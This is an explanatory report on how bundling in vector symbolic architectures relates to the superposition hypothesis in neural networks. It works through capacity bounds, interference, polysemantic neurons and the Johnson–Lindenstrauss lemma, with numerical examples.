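# Bundling in vector symbolic architectures and the superposition hypothesis about neural networks

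## What do bundling and the superposition hypothesis each claim?

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are computing schemes that represent each symbol by a long vector, usually a random one, and combine the vectors with a few fixed operations. The simplest operation, bundling, adds the vectors of several items. The sum stays similar enough to each vector that a comparison can later show which items went in. The superposition hypothesis is the conjecture that an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving the properties overlapping directions and adding up the directions of those that are present.

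Bundling and the superposition hypothesis involve the same arithmetic, but results about bundling are mathematical, while the hypothesis is an empirical conjecture. A bundling result gives the error with which a procedure recovers vectors from their sum, given how a designer drew them and how many were added. The superposition hypothesis is about networks whose internal vectors nobody chose. It may hold for some networks and fail for others, and no theorem about random vectors can settle which. The mathematics of bundling carries over to a network to the extent that its learned vectors resemble the ones designers draw.

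### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers of units (neurons), and each neuron outputs one number for a given input. The list of these numbers for a layer is the layer's activation vector, h. If the layer has m neurons, h is a point in an m-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls the "activation space".

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, offer "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Suppose that feature number i has a direction wᵢ, which is a fixed vector in activation space, and a strength fᵢ, which varies from input to input and is zero when the property is absent. With n features in all, the activation vector is

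h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Σ fᵢwᵢ.

A French sentence about a dog would then produce a vector containing some amount of both the French direction and the dog direction. The full set of directions is called the code. If the directions are the columns of an m × n matrix W and f is the list of strengths, the sum is h = Wf.

The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks work in roughly this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made superposition central to interpretability research, points out that the hypothesis covers only the step from features to activations. The network can use any nonlinear computation to work out from raw text that a dog is present.

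Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that linear features are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, that they are the best representation of only some concepts. The evidence favours the weak version. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activation vectors, succeed for many concepts in many models, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour predictably. For example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes how researchers amplified a component that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's responses then centred on the bridge. As evidence against the strong version, Barez and colleagues list features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

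Work on the board game Othello shows how hard it can be to test whether representations are linear. Researchers trained a language model on the game's moves and found that a nonlinear probe could recover the state of the board from its activations, while a linear probe could not. This seemed to be evidence against linear representation. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports that the linear probe had been trained on the wrong features. The model encoded "my colour" and "the opponent's colour" rather than "black" and "white", and a linear probe worked for these. One of the paper's authors had informally predicted this outcome, so the hypothesis passed a test it could have failed. But the result also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a defender can answer any failed probe by proposing a different set of features.

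### Bundling three symbols

In a small example of bundling, four symbols each have a vector of eight numbers, every one either +1 or −1. Adding the vectors for USA, Mexico and Peru gives (1, 1, −3, 1, 1, −1, 3, −1). We can find out what this sum contains by taking its inner product with each of the four known vectors, which means multiplying them position by position and adding the results.

| Symbol | Vector | Inner product with the sum | Divided by 8 |
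|---|---|---|---|
| USA | + + − + − − + − | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mexico | + − − − + − + + | 6 | 0.75 |
| Peru | − + − + + + + − | 8 | 1.00 |
| Kenya (not in the set) | + + + − − + + + | −2 | −0.25 |

If the vectors did not overlap, the last column would be 1 for every member of the set and 0 for Kenya. The actual values are close enough to these that a threshold of 0.5 sorts all four symbols correctly. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) describes the same scheme with vectors whose entries are ±1. The designer keeps a codebook of known vectors and builds the bundle to be similar to each of its constituents, so comparing the bundle with the codebook retrieves them.

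Real VSAs use vectors with many more dimensions, because random vectors get closer to orthogonal (an inner product of zero) as the number of dimensions grows. On the scale of the table's last column, two random ±1 vectors with m dimensions typically overlap by 1/√m, which is about 0.35 for eight dimensions and 0.01 for ten thousand.

If fᵢ is 1 when symbol i belongs to the set and 0 when it does not, the bundle is Σ fᵢwᵢ, the same expression as the activation vector under the linear representation hypothesis. *Vector Field Transforms* (2026) defines bundling as a plain element-wise sum of vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) writes the linear representation hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors, without strengths, so the two formulas differ only in notation. In a network, however, a feature can be weakly or strongly present, while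 a symbol is either in the set or not.

Because of this identity, bundling and superposition both lose information about how items are arranged. Zhang and McCoy observe that a plain sum of the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 is the same whether the sequence was 2, 1, 7 or 2, 7, 1. VSAs handle this with a separate operation, binding, which combines each item with its position or role before the vectors are summed. Elhage and colleagues set this problem aside and treat a red triangle beside a blue square as the joint presence of "red", "triangle", "blue" and "square".

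### Interference and sparsity

The errors in the table come from overlap. Scale all the vectors to length 1 and read feature i with its own direction, a method that goes by the name of tied readout. The result is

wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), where the sum runs over all j other than i.

The term fᵢ is the strength we want to recover. The terms after it are interference from the other active vectors, which VSA researchers call cross-talk. For the USA, the interference was +0.25, all from Peru.

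The amount of interference depends on the number of features or stored vectors available (n), the number of dimensions (m), and the number of features or vectors active or added together at once (k). In the example, n = 4, m = 8 and k = 3. In a VSA, k is the size of the set, while in a network it varies with the input. Sparsity means that k is small compared with n, so most strengths are zero and contribute nothing to the interference. Elhage and colleagues build sparsity into their synthetic data by making each feature zero with a fixed probability S, which leaves about (1 − S)n features active at a time. They expect many features in language models to be very sparse. For example, a model may know about people with a modest public profile, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

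Sparsity in this sense is a property of the list of strengths f. The vector h can still be dense, with every component in use. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) makes this density a principle for VSAs, with each item spread evenly over all the components and any subset of the components representing the same thing as the whole vector, but less precisely.

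The interference was avoidable with four symbols in eight dimensions, because a designer could have picked four mutually orthogonal vectors and read every symbol back exactly. But an m-dimensional space holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so some overlap is certain once n exceeds m. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions and benefit from doing so. In the account of Elhage and colleagues, a small network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one. It represents its features by almost orthogonal directions, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The network can tolerate this noise because sparse features are seldom active together and because its nonlinear steps can filter out small errors.

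"More features than dimensions" is still a loose criterion, because any number of directions in a space can be called features. Shi and colleagues also require that the features' strengths can be read back. In their definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated class recovers each of them to a stated tolerance. The choice of class can determine whether the same set of directions meets this definition. For example, suppose two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) reads f₁ from h and f₂ from −h, and is wrong only when both features are active at once, so its unexplained share of the variance shrinks towards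 zero as the features grow sparser.

### Who chooses the vectors and who reads them

In a VSA, one person or program draws the vectors, keeps the codebook, decides how many items go into a sum and picks the procedure that reads them out. The designer can therefore choose a code with the readout in mind. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) treats recovering the items as essential and notes that it can be very hard. When the sum is noisy, finding even one codeword of a random binary linear code is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. A designer who runs into this can switch to a code with more structure. The designer also knows what went into the sum, so checking the readout is trivial.

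Training adjusts a neural network's directions until the network performs its task well, but it doesn't produce a codebook of those directions. Outside observers must estimate W and f from the activation vectors, without knowing n. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Shi and colleagues add that a direction researchers can describe well in words need not be one that the network uses.

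In a neural network, later layers use the activation vector, and they may need only a few of its features, at whatever accuracy the task rewards. The network may therefore use information that an outside observer fails to decode, and even when the observer succeeds, the network may decode the information differently. Any guarantee from bundling theory assumes a particular distribution of vectors and a particular readout, and researchers have to discover both for a trained network.

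### Two lines of descent

The VSA tradition grew out of an argument about whether neural networks could handle symbols. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations, which bind roles to fillers. Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which keep the bound vector at the same length as its parts, and published a book about them in 2003. Gayler (2004), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff’s challenges for cognitive neuroscience*, presented VSAs as a little-known family of models that could meet four challenges from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. These challenges amount to explaining how neurons could quickly build and transform the compositional structures of language. Pentti Kanerva's 2009 introduction used the field's other common name, hyperdimensional computing. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) survey these models in two parts.

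The superposition hypothesis came from studying the internals of trained models. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested that the vector a model learns for an ambiguous word may be a superposition of the vectors for its separate meanings. Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding. Meanwhile, researchers studying single neurons kept finding "polysemantic" ones, which respond to several unrelated things, and proposed superposition as the explanation. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, traces the idea to research on these neurons and, separately, to work on storing several whole models in one set of weights. The revised version names Arora's paper as the earliest reference its authors knew of.

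The paper's related work section discusses compressed sensing, sparse coding, disentanglement and neural coding at some length, but has no heading for VSAs. After publication, readers pointed out further connections to earlier research. Elhage and colleagues added a brief overview of these, with the caveat that they lacked a "sufficiently deep understanding of this work to offer a detailed review". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, likewise traces superposition to mathematics, saying that it arguably amounts to taking compressed sensing and frames seriously in neural networks. Zhang and McCoy, by contrast, name interpretability and VSAs as the two literatures that their paper combines.

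Because the two fields developed separately, they use the word "superposition" differently. In VSA it means bundling, and Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021) name "computing in superposition" as the distinguishing feature of the framework. A bundle counts as a superposition in VSA even if all its vectors are orthogonal. In interpretability, the word implies overlapping directions and usually n greater than m. From here on, "superposition" has its interpretability meaning, and "bundling" means the sum.

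### Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition

Polysemantic neurons prompted the hypothesis, but not every such neuron is evidence for it. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature, and the features do not interfere. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron outputs 0.71 for the first feature alone, −0.71 for the second alone, and zero when both are equally active. The second neuron outputs 0.71 for either feature alone. Someone who recorded the neurons one at a time would call both polysemantic, even though the directions are still perpendicular and the features still do not interfere.

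But the two directions are still orthogonal, so the inner product of h with each direction recovers that feature's strength exactly. There are also only as many features as dimensions (n = m = 2). The example therefore has polysemanticity without superposition. Elhage and colleagues note more generally that a code can involve every neuron in every feature and still have no more features than dimensions. A VSA with orthogonal vectors would be an extreme case of such a code.

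Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons (n > m) and every feature affects at least one neuron, some neuron must respond to two or more features. But a network can have polysemantic neurons for other reasons. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for all the features.

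This weakens part of the case for superposition in large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with synthetic features, so they knew what the true features were. To argue that the toy models resemble real networks, they relied mainly on observations of polysemanticity. Some of these observations go beyond the existence of polysemantic neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, which fits the prediction that rarer, higher-level features should share neurons more. This is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, and nobody has measured how sparse the true features are. Elhage and colleagues are much less certain that their geometric findings generalise than that superposition does.

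Sparse autoencoders have since recovered millions of features from the activations of language models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. This would settle the question by showing that n far exceeds m if all of them were features of the network itself, but Barez and colleagues do not accept that inference, because such methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. They conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Shi and colleagues identify an obstacle to any direct test. Their criterion is whether a decoder recovers the true strengths of the features, but the true features of a trained network are usually unknown.

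## How many random vectors can be bundled and still be read back?

A designer who draws n random vectors and adds k of them can calculate how often a given readout will fail. This failure rate is a baseline for the superposition hypothesis because it describes a network in which training has not arranged the feature directions.

### Signal and noise in a single score

Suppose the designer draws n vectors with m entries each, and every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of all the others. Adding k of the vectors gives the bundle h. Every vector has a squared length of m, so we divide the inner products of the tied readout by m:

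score of i = (wᵢ · h) / m.

If i is in the set, wᵢ is one of the added vectors and contributes m/m = 1. Each other member j contributes its overlap with wᵢ, (wᵢ · wⱼ)/m. The inner product wᵢ · wⱼ is a sum of m products, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance m. Dividing the inner product by m gives a variance of m/m² = 1/m. The overlaps with different members are independent, so their variances add.

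| | Mean score | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol in the set | 1 | (k − 1)/m |
| Symbol not in the set | 0 | k/m |

The means are 1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of about √(k/m), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(m/k). The codebook's size does not affect this ratio, because vectors outside the set add nothing to the sum. It matters only because the readout has to reject n − k non-members and could wrongly accept any of them.

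In a network, the active features would also have unequal strengths. When one feature is read back, the signal is its own strength, and the noise variance is the sum of the other features' squared strengths, divided by m. A feature with a strength of 0.2 among twenty features with a strength of 1 would need about 25 times as many dimensions to stand out as clearly as they do.

### Why the number of dimensions grows as k log n

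A threshold of 1/2 lies midway between the two means. The readout makes a false alarm when a non-member scores above it and a miss when a member scores below it. A non-member's score is a sum of km independent signs, divided by m. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, limits the probability that a sum of N signs reaches t to exp(−t²/2N). Here N = km and t = m/2, so for one non-member

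P(false alarm) ≤ exp(−(m/2)² / 2km) = exp(−m/8k).

A member's noise comes from only k − 1 vectors, so a miss is no more likely than this. The readout tests n symbols, and the probability that it gets any of them wrong is at most n times as large. To keep that probability below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ 8k ln(n/δ).

The number of dimensions needed, m, therefore grows in proportion to k but only logarithmically with n. A tighter bound would not remove the logarithm, because the largest of n independent normal draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring non-member so reaches about √(2 ln n) × √(k/m), which is below 1/2 only if m exceeds roughly 8k ln n.

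For bundling 20 symbols from a codebook of 10,000 with a 1% risk of any error, the bound gives about 2,210 dimensions. Expanding the codebook ten thousand times, to 100 million symbols, raises this by two thirds, to about 3,680. Doubling the number of bundled vectors, however, doubles the required dimensions. A VSA with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 symbols can bundle about 90 of them at the same 1% risk.

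The guarantee is for a typical set of k symbols, and some sets in a codebook may still fail. We fixed the set before drawing the vectors, so δ is the probability that the draw fails for that one set. Equivalently, if the designer draws one codebook and then picks sets at random, the share that fail is at most δ on average.

Simulations that use few candidates may not show the logarithm. In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) added k random real-valued m-dimensional vectors of length 1 and compared the sum with each of those vectors and with k others that were not in it. They counted a vector as present if the cosine of its angle with the sum exceeded 2/√m. By this standard, roughly 50 vectors fitted into 256 dimensions, 100 into 512 and 200 into 1,024. With a stricter threshold of 3/√m, half as many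 fitted.

These capacities are proportional to m and do not depend on n. This follows from setting the threshold at 2/√m. A member's cosine is about 1/√k, which falls below the threshold once k exceeds m/4. But a non-member's cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so about 2.3% of non-members will exceed the threshold by chance. That is one or two false alarms among 50 other vectors, and about 230 in a codebook of 10,000.

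### Twenty symbols out of ten thousand

The normal distribution gives sharper numbers than Hoeffding's bound, because a sum of many independent signs is very nearly normal. Take n = 10,000 symbols, k = 20 bundled vectors and m = 1,000 dimensions:

1. The noise variance is 20/1,000 = 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0.141.
2. The threshold of 0.5 lies 0.5/0.141 = 3.54 standard deviations above the mean score of a non-member.
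3. A normal variable exceeds its mean by that much with a probability of about 0.000203.
4. There are 9,980 non-members, so we should expect 9,980 × 0.000203 ≈ 2 false alarms.

With 2,000 dimensions, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1. The threshold is now 5 standard deviations away, the tail probability falls to 0.000000287, and the expected number of false alarms is about 0.003.

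| Dimensions (m) | Standard deviation of the noise | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Expected false alarms | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.200 | 2.50 | 62 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.141 | 3.54 | 2.0 | 0.003 |
| 1,500 | 0.115 | 4.33 | 0.07 | 0.00009 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

The readout goes from useless to almost perfect between 500 and 2,000 dimensions. The change is abrupt because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance, and that square is proportional to m.

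The table also shows that 1/2 is a poor threshold when non-members greatly outnumber members, since nearly all the errors are false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.6 at m = 1,000 reduces the expected number of errors from 2 to about 0.15 (0.11 false alarms and 0.04 misses). A designer can easily make this adjustment because n and k are known. In a neural network, a learned bias before a ReLU could adjust the threshold in a similar way.

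### Picking the best match instead of using a threshold

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed a readout that needs no threshold. Their network stores a sequence of k symbols from an alphabet of n, such as the 26 letters and a space. Before adding each new symbol, it transforms the running sum with a fixed matrix, such as a permutation. A letter in position 3 then has, in effect, a different random vector from the same letter in position 7, so k can exceed n. The readout undoes the transformation for a given position, scores all n symbols and picks the one with the highest score.

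The probability p of picking the right symbol is

p = ∫ φ(x) [Φ(x + s)]ⁿ⁻¹ dx, with s = √(m/k),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable falls below x. The integral runs over all values of x, the deviation of the correct symbol's score from its own mean, measured in standard deviations. The correct score then lies x + s above the mean of the wrong ones. One wrong symbol scores lower with probability Φ(x + s), and all n − 1 of them do with that probability raised to the power n − 1. If s is zero, the formula gives 1/n, the accuracy of guessing.

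In simulations by Frady and colleagues, the formula's predictions matched the accuracy of VSAs with ±1, normally distributed or complex entries. They conclude that the distribution of the entries makes no difference when k is large. Setting many entries of the code vectors to zero also leaves s unchanged, because it weakens the signal and the noise equally. Flipping a fraction of the stored signs does lower s, but adding dimensions can make up for it. Flipping a tenth of them lowers s about as much as removing 36% of the dimensions.

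Their conclusion about distributions holds only if the entries average zero, as they do in all these codes. If the entries are instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the entries of the bundle average k/2, and a vector that happens to contain many ones scores high whether or not it belongs to the set. The signal-to-noise ratio then drops from about √(m/k) to about (√m)/k unless the readout first subtracts the average. This matters for the comparison with neural networks because activations after a ReLU are never negative.

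Frady and colleagues call their task classification because every position contains a symbol and the readout only has to identify it. In detection, some positions are empty, so the readout also needs a threshold. The correct symbol's score must be the highest and exceed that threshold, so detection can be no more accurate than classification. Testing every symbol in a codebook for membership is a demanding form of detection. So is reading features from an activation vector, because the number of active features isn't known in advance.

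The numbers from the earlier example show how much easier classification is. With n = 10,000, k = 20 and m = 1,000, the threshold of 1/2 produced about two false alarms. Picking the best match for one position of a sequence fails only about 0.3% of the time. A best match goes wrong when a wrong score overtakes the correct one. The difference between the two scores has mean 1 and variance 2k/m, so its mean is √(m/2k) standard deviations from zero, which is 5 in this case. The threshold of 1/2 reaches a distance of 5 only at 2,000 dimensions. For small error rates ε, Frady and colleagues derive the approximation

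m ≈ 4k ln((n − 1)/2ε),

which has a factor of 4 where the threshold calculation has 8.

### The earlier estimates

In Tony Plate's estimate for holographic reduced representations, success means that all k members score above a threshold and all other symbols score below it. In the version that Frady and colleagues quote, the required number of dimensions is less than 8k ln(n/ε), where ε is now the probability of any error. This has the same form as the bound derived above.

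Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, instead require every member of the bundle to outscore every non-member. For one member and one non-member, the difference between the inner products has mean m and variance (2k − 1)m. The non-member therefore wins with probability T(√(m/(2k − 1))), where T(x) is the probability that a normal variable lies at least x standard deviations above its mean. With N non-members there are kN such pairs, so the probability of a perfect ranking is about

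1 − kN × T(√(m/(2k − 1))).

Their "small" system bundles 20 vectors and must reject 1,000 others. For a distance of 4.8 standard deviations, the formula gives m = 4.8² × 39 ≈ 899 and an error probability of 1.6%. In 200 simulations of the system, about 350 dimensions were enough for 18 of the 20 highest-scoring vectors to be members, and 900 dimensions gave a perfect ranking 98% of the time.

| System | Bundled (k) | Others | Simulation: 90% of the top k are members | Simulation: perfect ranking in 98% of trials | Formula of Gallant and Okaywe | Plate's bound, 1% error |
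|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 1,000 | 350 | 900 | 899 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 100 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 6,927 | 13,000 |
| Large | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | – | – | 90,000 | 148,000 |

The formula agrees closely with the simulations. Gallant and Okaywe suggest that Plate's figures are higher because his bound is looser, or possibly because he used normally distributed entries instead of ±1. His figures are also higher because he sets a harder task. For the small system and a 1% error, a perfect ranking takes about 930 dimensions. With a fixed threshold of 1/2, the same normal approximation gives about 1,450, and Plate's bound gives nearly 2,000. The harder task and the looser bound each account for about half of the gap. Plate's own simulations needed only 850 to 900 dimensions for 14 bundled vectors and 1,000 others, at 99% accuracy.

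Ranking has the drawback that the reader must know k to tell where the list of members ends. The 350-dimensional result may still be the most relevant one for neural networks. Gallant and Okaywe point out that a system learning from bundles often needs far fewer dimensions than error-free recognition does, because most tasks do not depend on identifying every item.

### About half a bit per neuron

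Capacity can also mean the amount of information that someone can recover from the bundle. If the readout identifies an item with probability p and its errors fall equally on the n − 1 wrong symbols, the item yields

p log₂(pn) + (1 − p) log₂(n(1 − p)/(n − 1)) bits.

Frady and colleagues multiply this by k, divide by m and find the k that maximises the result. For an alphabet of 27 symbols, the maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron (what this report calls a dimension), and it rises above 0.5 bits for large alphabets. Plate's approximation implies 0.11 bits for 27 symbols, which is too low because the approximation is accurate only when errors are rare, and they are common at the maximum. According to the accuracy formula, the maximum occurs at roughly six dimensions per stored item, where about three in ten readouts are wrong. A user would need an error-correcting code to get reliable data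 from those readouts.

A bundle holds much less information per dimension when it has to be read back reliably. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 symbols are in a bundle takes about 205 bits. The worked example used 2,000 dimensions to store this with almost no errors, which is about 0.1 bits per dimension.

A bundle's entries contain more information than the readout recovers. When k = 2, each entry of the sum is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its entropy is therefore 1.5 bits, while the capacity is about 0.5 bits. Frady and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy and to the simplicity of the readout, since a linear score is enough to separate any stored item from the rest. Training the vectors by gradient descent did not raise the capacity in their experiment.

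A code can reach 1 bit per neuron if the designer gives each item its own short block of entries, as in ordinary computer memory, instead of adding overlapping vectors. In simulations by Frady and colleagues, such a code failed completely at small amounts of noise that random vectors with enough dimensions could tolerate.

### Rounded, complex and sparse vectors

So far the bundle has been a plain sum, but many VSAs alter the sum afterwards. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) lists eleven implementations. One with ±1 vectors keeps the integer sum. Three that use real numbers rescale the sum to length 1, which multiplies all scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Others round each entry to one of two values, limit it to the range from −1 to 1, or, for complex numbers, keep only the angle. Sparse binary VSAs use a logical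 OR instead of addition.

Suppose we round the bundle h by keeping only the sign of each entry. In any one position, the products of that sign with the entries of the k members add up to the absolute value of the entry of h, which averages about √(2k/π). Each member's average share is therefore √(2/(πk)), while the noise in one position has variance 1. Over m positions the signal-to-noise ratio is √(2m/(πk)), compared with √(m/k) for the plain sum, so rounding raises the required number of dimensions by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57.

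The same argument applies to complex entries of length 1 when the bundle keeps only the angles. The signal-to-noise ratio is √(πm/2k), so the vectors need about 0.64 times as many entries as in the plain real sum. For the same number of entries, complex vectors therefore allow the largest bundles, real or integer sums the next largest, and rounded binary vectors the smallest.

Counting entries favours complex vectors, however, because each complex entry consists of two real numbers. When Frady and colleagues count both parts, the advantage disappears for sums that keep their magnitudes. Rounded vectors do better when size is measured in bits. The 2,000 integers in the worked example need at least 3.2 bits each, or about 6,400 bits in total, while a rounded bundle is as reliable with about 3,140 bits.

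Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2026), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove that testing membership in a bundle rounded once, after all the vectors have been added, requires m of order k log(n/δ), the same growth as for the plain sum. An earlier version of the paper, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), shows that if the system rounds after every addition, an entry in a bundle of r vectors agrees with the corresponding entry of the first vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ. After ten vectors that is 50.1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

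Clarkson and colleagues also observe that VSA researchers who bundled sparse binary vectors with a logical OR had independently invented the Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 for testing set membership. A Bloom filter assigns each symbol a few random positions in a row of bits and sets those bits to 1 when the symbol is added to the set. A symbol passes the test if all its bits are 1, so members always pass, and a non-member passes only if the set's members happen to have set all its bits.

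By the standard formula, a Bloom filter would need about 630 bits to match the false-alarm rate of the worked example, which uses 2,000 dimensions. The plain sum with a tied readout is therefore an inefficient way to store a set. Its advantages are that the bundle is a linear function of its inputs and tolerates noise. In a Bloom filter, by contrast, a single bit flipping from 1 to 0 causes every member that uses that bit to be rejected.

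### One fixed set or every set

Clarkson and colleagues treat the plain sum as a form of sketching, which compresses large vectors or matrices with random linear maps while roughly preserving lengths and angles. The strengths f in h = Wf are now zeros and ones, and W is divided by √m. The squared length of f is the size of the set, and the inner product of two such vectors is the number of elements their sets share. Both quantities can be estimated from the bundles if the scaled W nearly preserves lengths and inner products. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees this property for random matrices.

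Clarkson and colleagues find that m of order k log(n/δ) is enough for all n membership tests on one set, provided the set is fixed before the vectors are drawn. This agrees with the calculation above. For intersections, they consider M pairs of sets, also fixed in advance, where the product of the two set sizes is at most P. If m is of order P log(M/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, rounding the inner product of each pair's bundles to the nearest integer gives the exact size of every intersection.

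Estimating the size of an intersection takes many more dimensions than testing membership. Two disjoint sets with 20 members each have 400 pairs of vectors, and each pair contributes noise with variance 1/m to the inner product of the bundles. Putting an error of 1/2 at five standard deviations, as in the membership example, takes 40,000 dimensions instead of 2,000. An approximate answer takes fewer. For an error of at most ε times the geometric mean of the two set sizes, m of order log(1/δ)/ε² is enough for one pair of sets, however large they are.

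For sparse vectors, if the bundle records how many times each position has received a 1 (a counting Bloom filter), the bound on m instead grows with the number of elements found only in the first set times the number found only in the second. A small m is therefore enough to compare two large sets that differ in a handful of elements. This guarantee, too, is for a pair of sets fixed in advance.

None of these results covers every set at once. In the worked example, we expected 0.003 false alarms at 2,000 dimensions for a set chosen without looking at the vectors. But an adversary who inspects the codebook could pick a symbol and bundle the 20 others whose vectors overlap most with it. Overlaps have a standard deviation of 1/√2,000, or 0.022, and the 20 largest of about 10,000 average 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.071. These 20 overlaps add up to a score of about 1.4 for the absent symbol,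 higher than a real member's average score. A guarantee that no such set exists requires a different argument and, with a tied readout, more dimensions.

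## What do the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and compressed sensing guarantee?

Papers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma or compressed sensing to make it plausible that a layer holds far more features than it has dimensions. Such arguments can conflate three different counts: how many directions fit into m dimensions with small pairwise overlaps, how many features a readout can recover from a typical sum, and how many it can recover from every possible sum. All three grow exponentially with m if the number of active features, k, stays fixed, but they depend on k differently. Keeping pairwise overlaps small does not depend on k, while reading typical sums requires a number of dimensions proportional to k, and reading every sum can require a number proportional to k².

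### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions

In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear map can take any N points into a low-dimensional space while almost preserving the distances between them. For a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, on the order of (ln N)/ε² dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value, however many dimensions the points started in. A suitably scaled random matrix works with high probability, as long as the choice of points doesn't depend on the matrix.

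To get a code from the lemma, take n mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1 in an n-dimensional space, add the origin, and map them all into m dimensions. If w₁, …, wₙ are the images of the vectors, every squared length is within ε of 1 and every squared distance |wᵢ − wⱼ|² is within 2ε of 2. The overlap of two images is

wᵢ · wⱼ = (|wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|² − |wᵢ − wⱼ|²)/2,

which is therefore between −2ε and 2ε.

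A direct count is simpler. Draw n random ±1 vectors and divide them by √m, so that each has length 1.

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, two of them overlap by ε or more, in either direction, with a probability of at most 2 exp(−mε²/2).
2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair does so is at most n(n − 1) exp(−mε²/2).
3. This is below 1 if n is at most exp(mε²/4), so at least one code of that size has all its overlaps below ε.

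Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use the same argument to show that neurons can store exponentially many features. But the exponent can be small. For 2,000 dimensions and overlaps below 0.1, the formula gives exp(5), or about 148 directions, which is fewer than the 2,000 orthogonal directions already available. The count rises to about 490 million if overlaps of up to 0.2 are allowed, or if the overlap limit stays at 0.1 and there are 8,000 dimensions.

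Careful design cannot improve much on these random codes. The matrix of all overlaps, WᵀW, has ones on its diagonal and entries of size at most ε elsewhere, and its rank is at most m. Garg and colleagues quote a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon that such an n × n matrix has rank at least of order (ln n)/(ε² ln(1/ε)) if ε is between 1/√n and 1/2. So m must be at least of this order, and random vectors need only a factor of order ln(1/ε) more.

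### Three vectors that add to zero

None of this yet guarantees that the active features can be recovered from a sum. Three vectors of length 1 at 120° to each other are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature is active with strength 1, its score is 1 and the others score −1/2, so a ReLU removes the interference completely. But if all three are active with the same strength, the sum is the zero vector. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can then tell whether all three features are active or none are.

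*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the same collision with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point of the plane because they differ by equal amounts of all three colours. If at most two colours can be present at once, each point corresponds to only one set of strengths. Whether the strengths can be recovered therefore depends on which sums can occur as well as on the angles between the directions.

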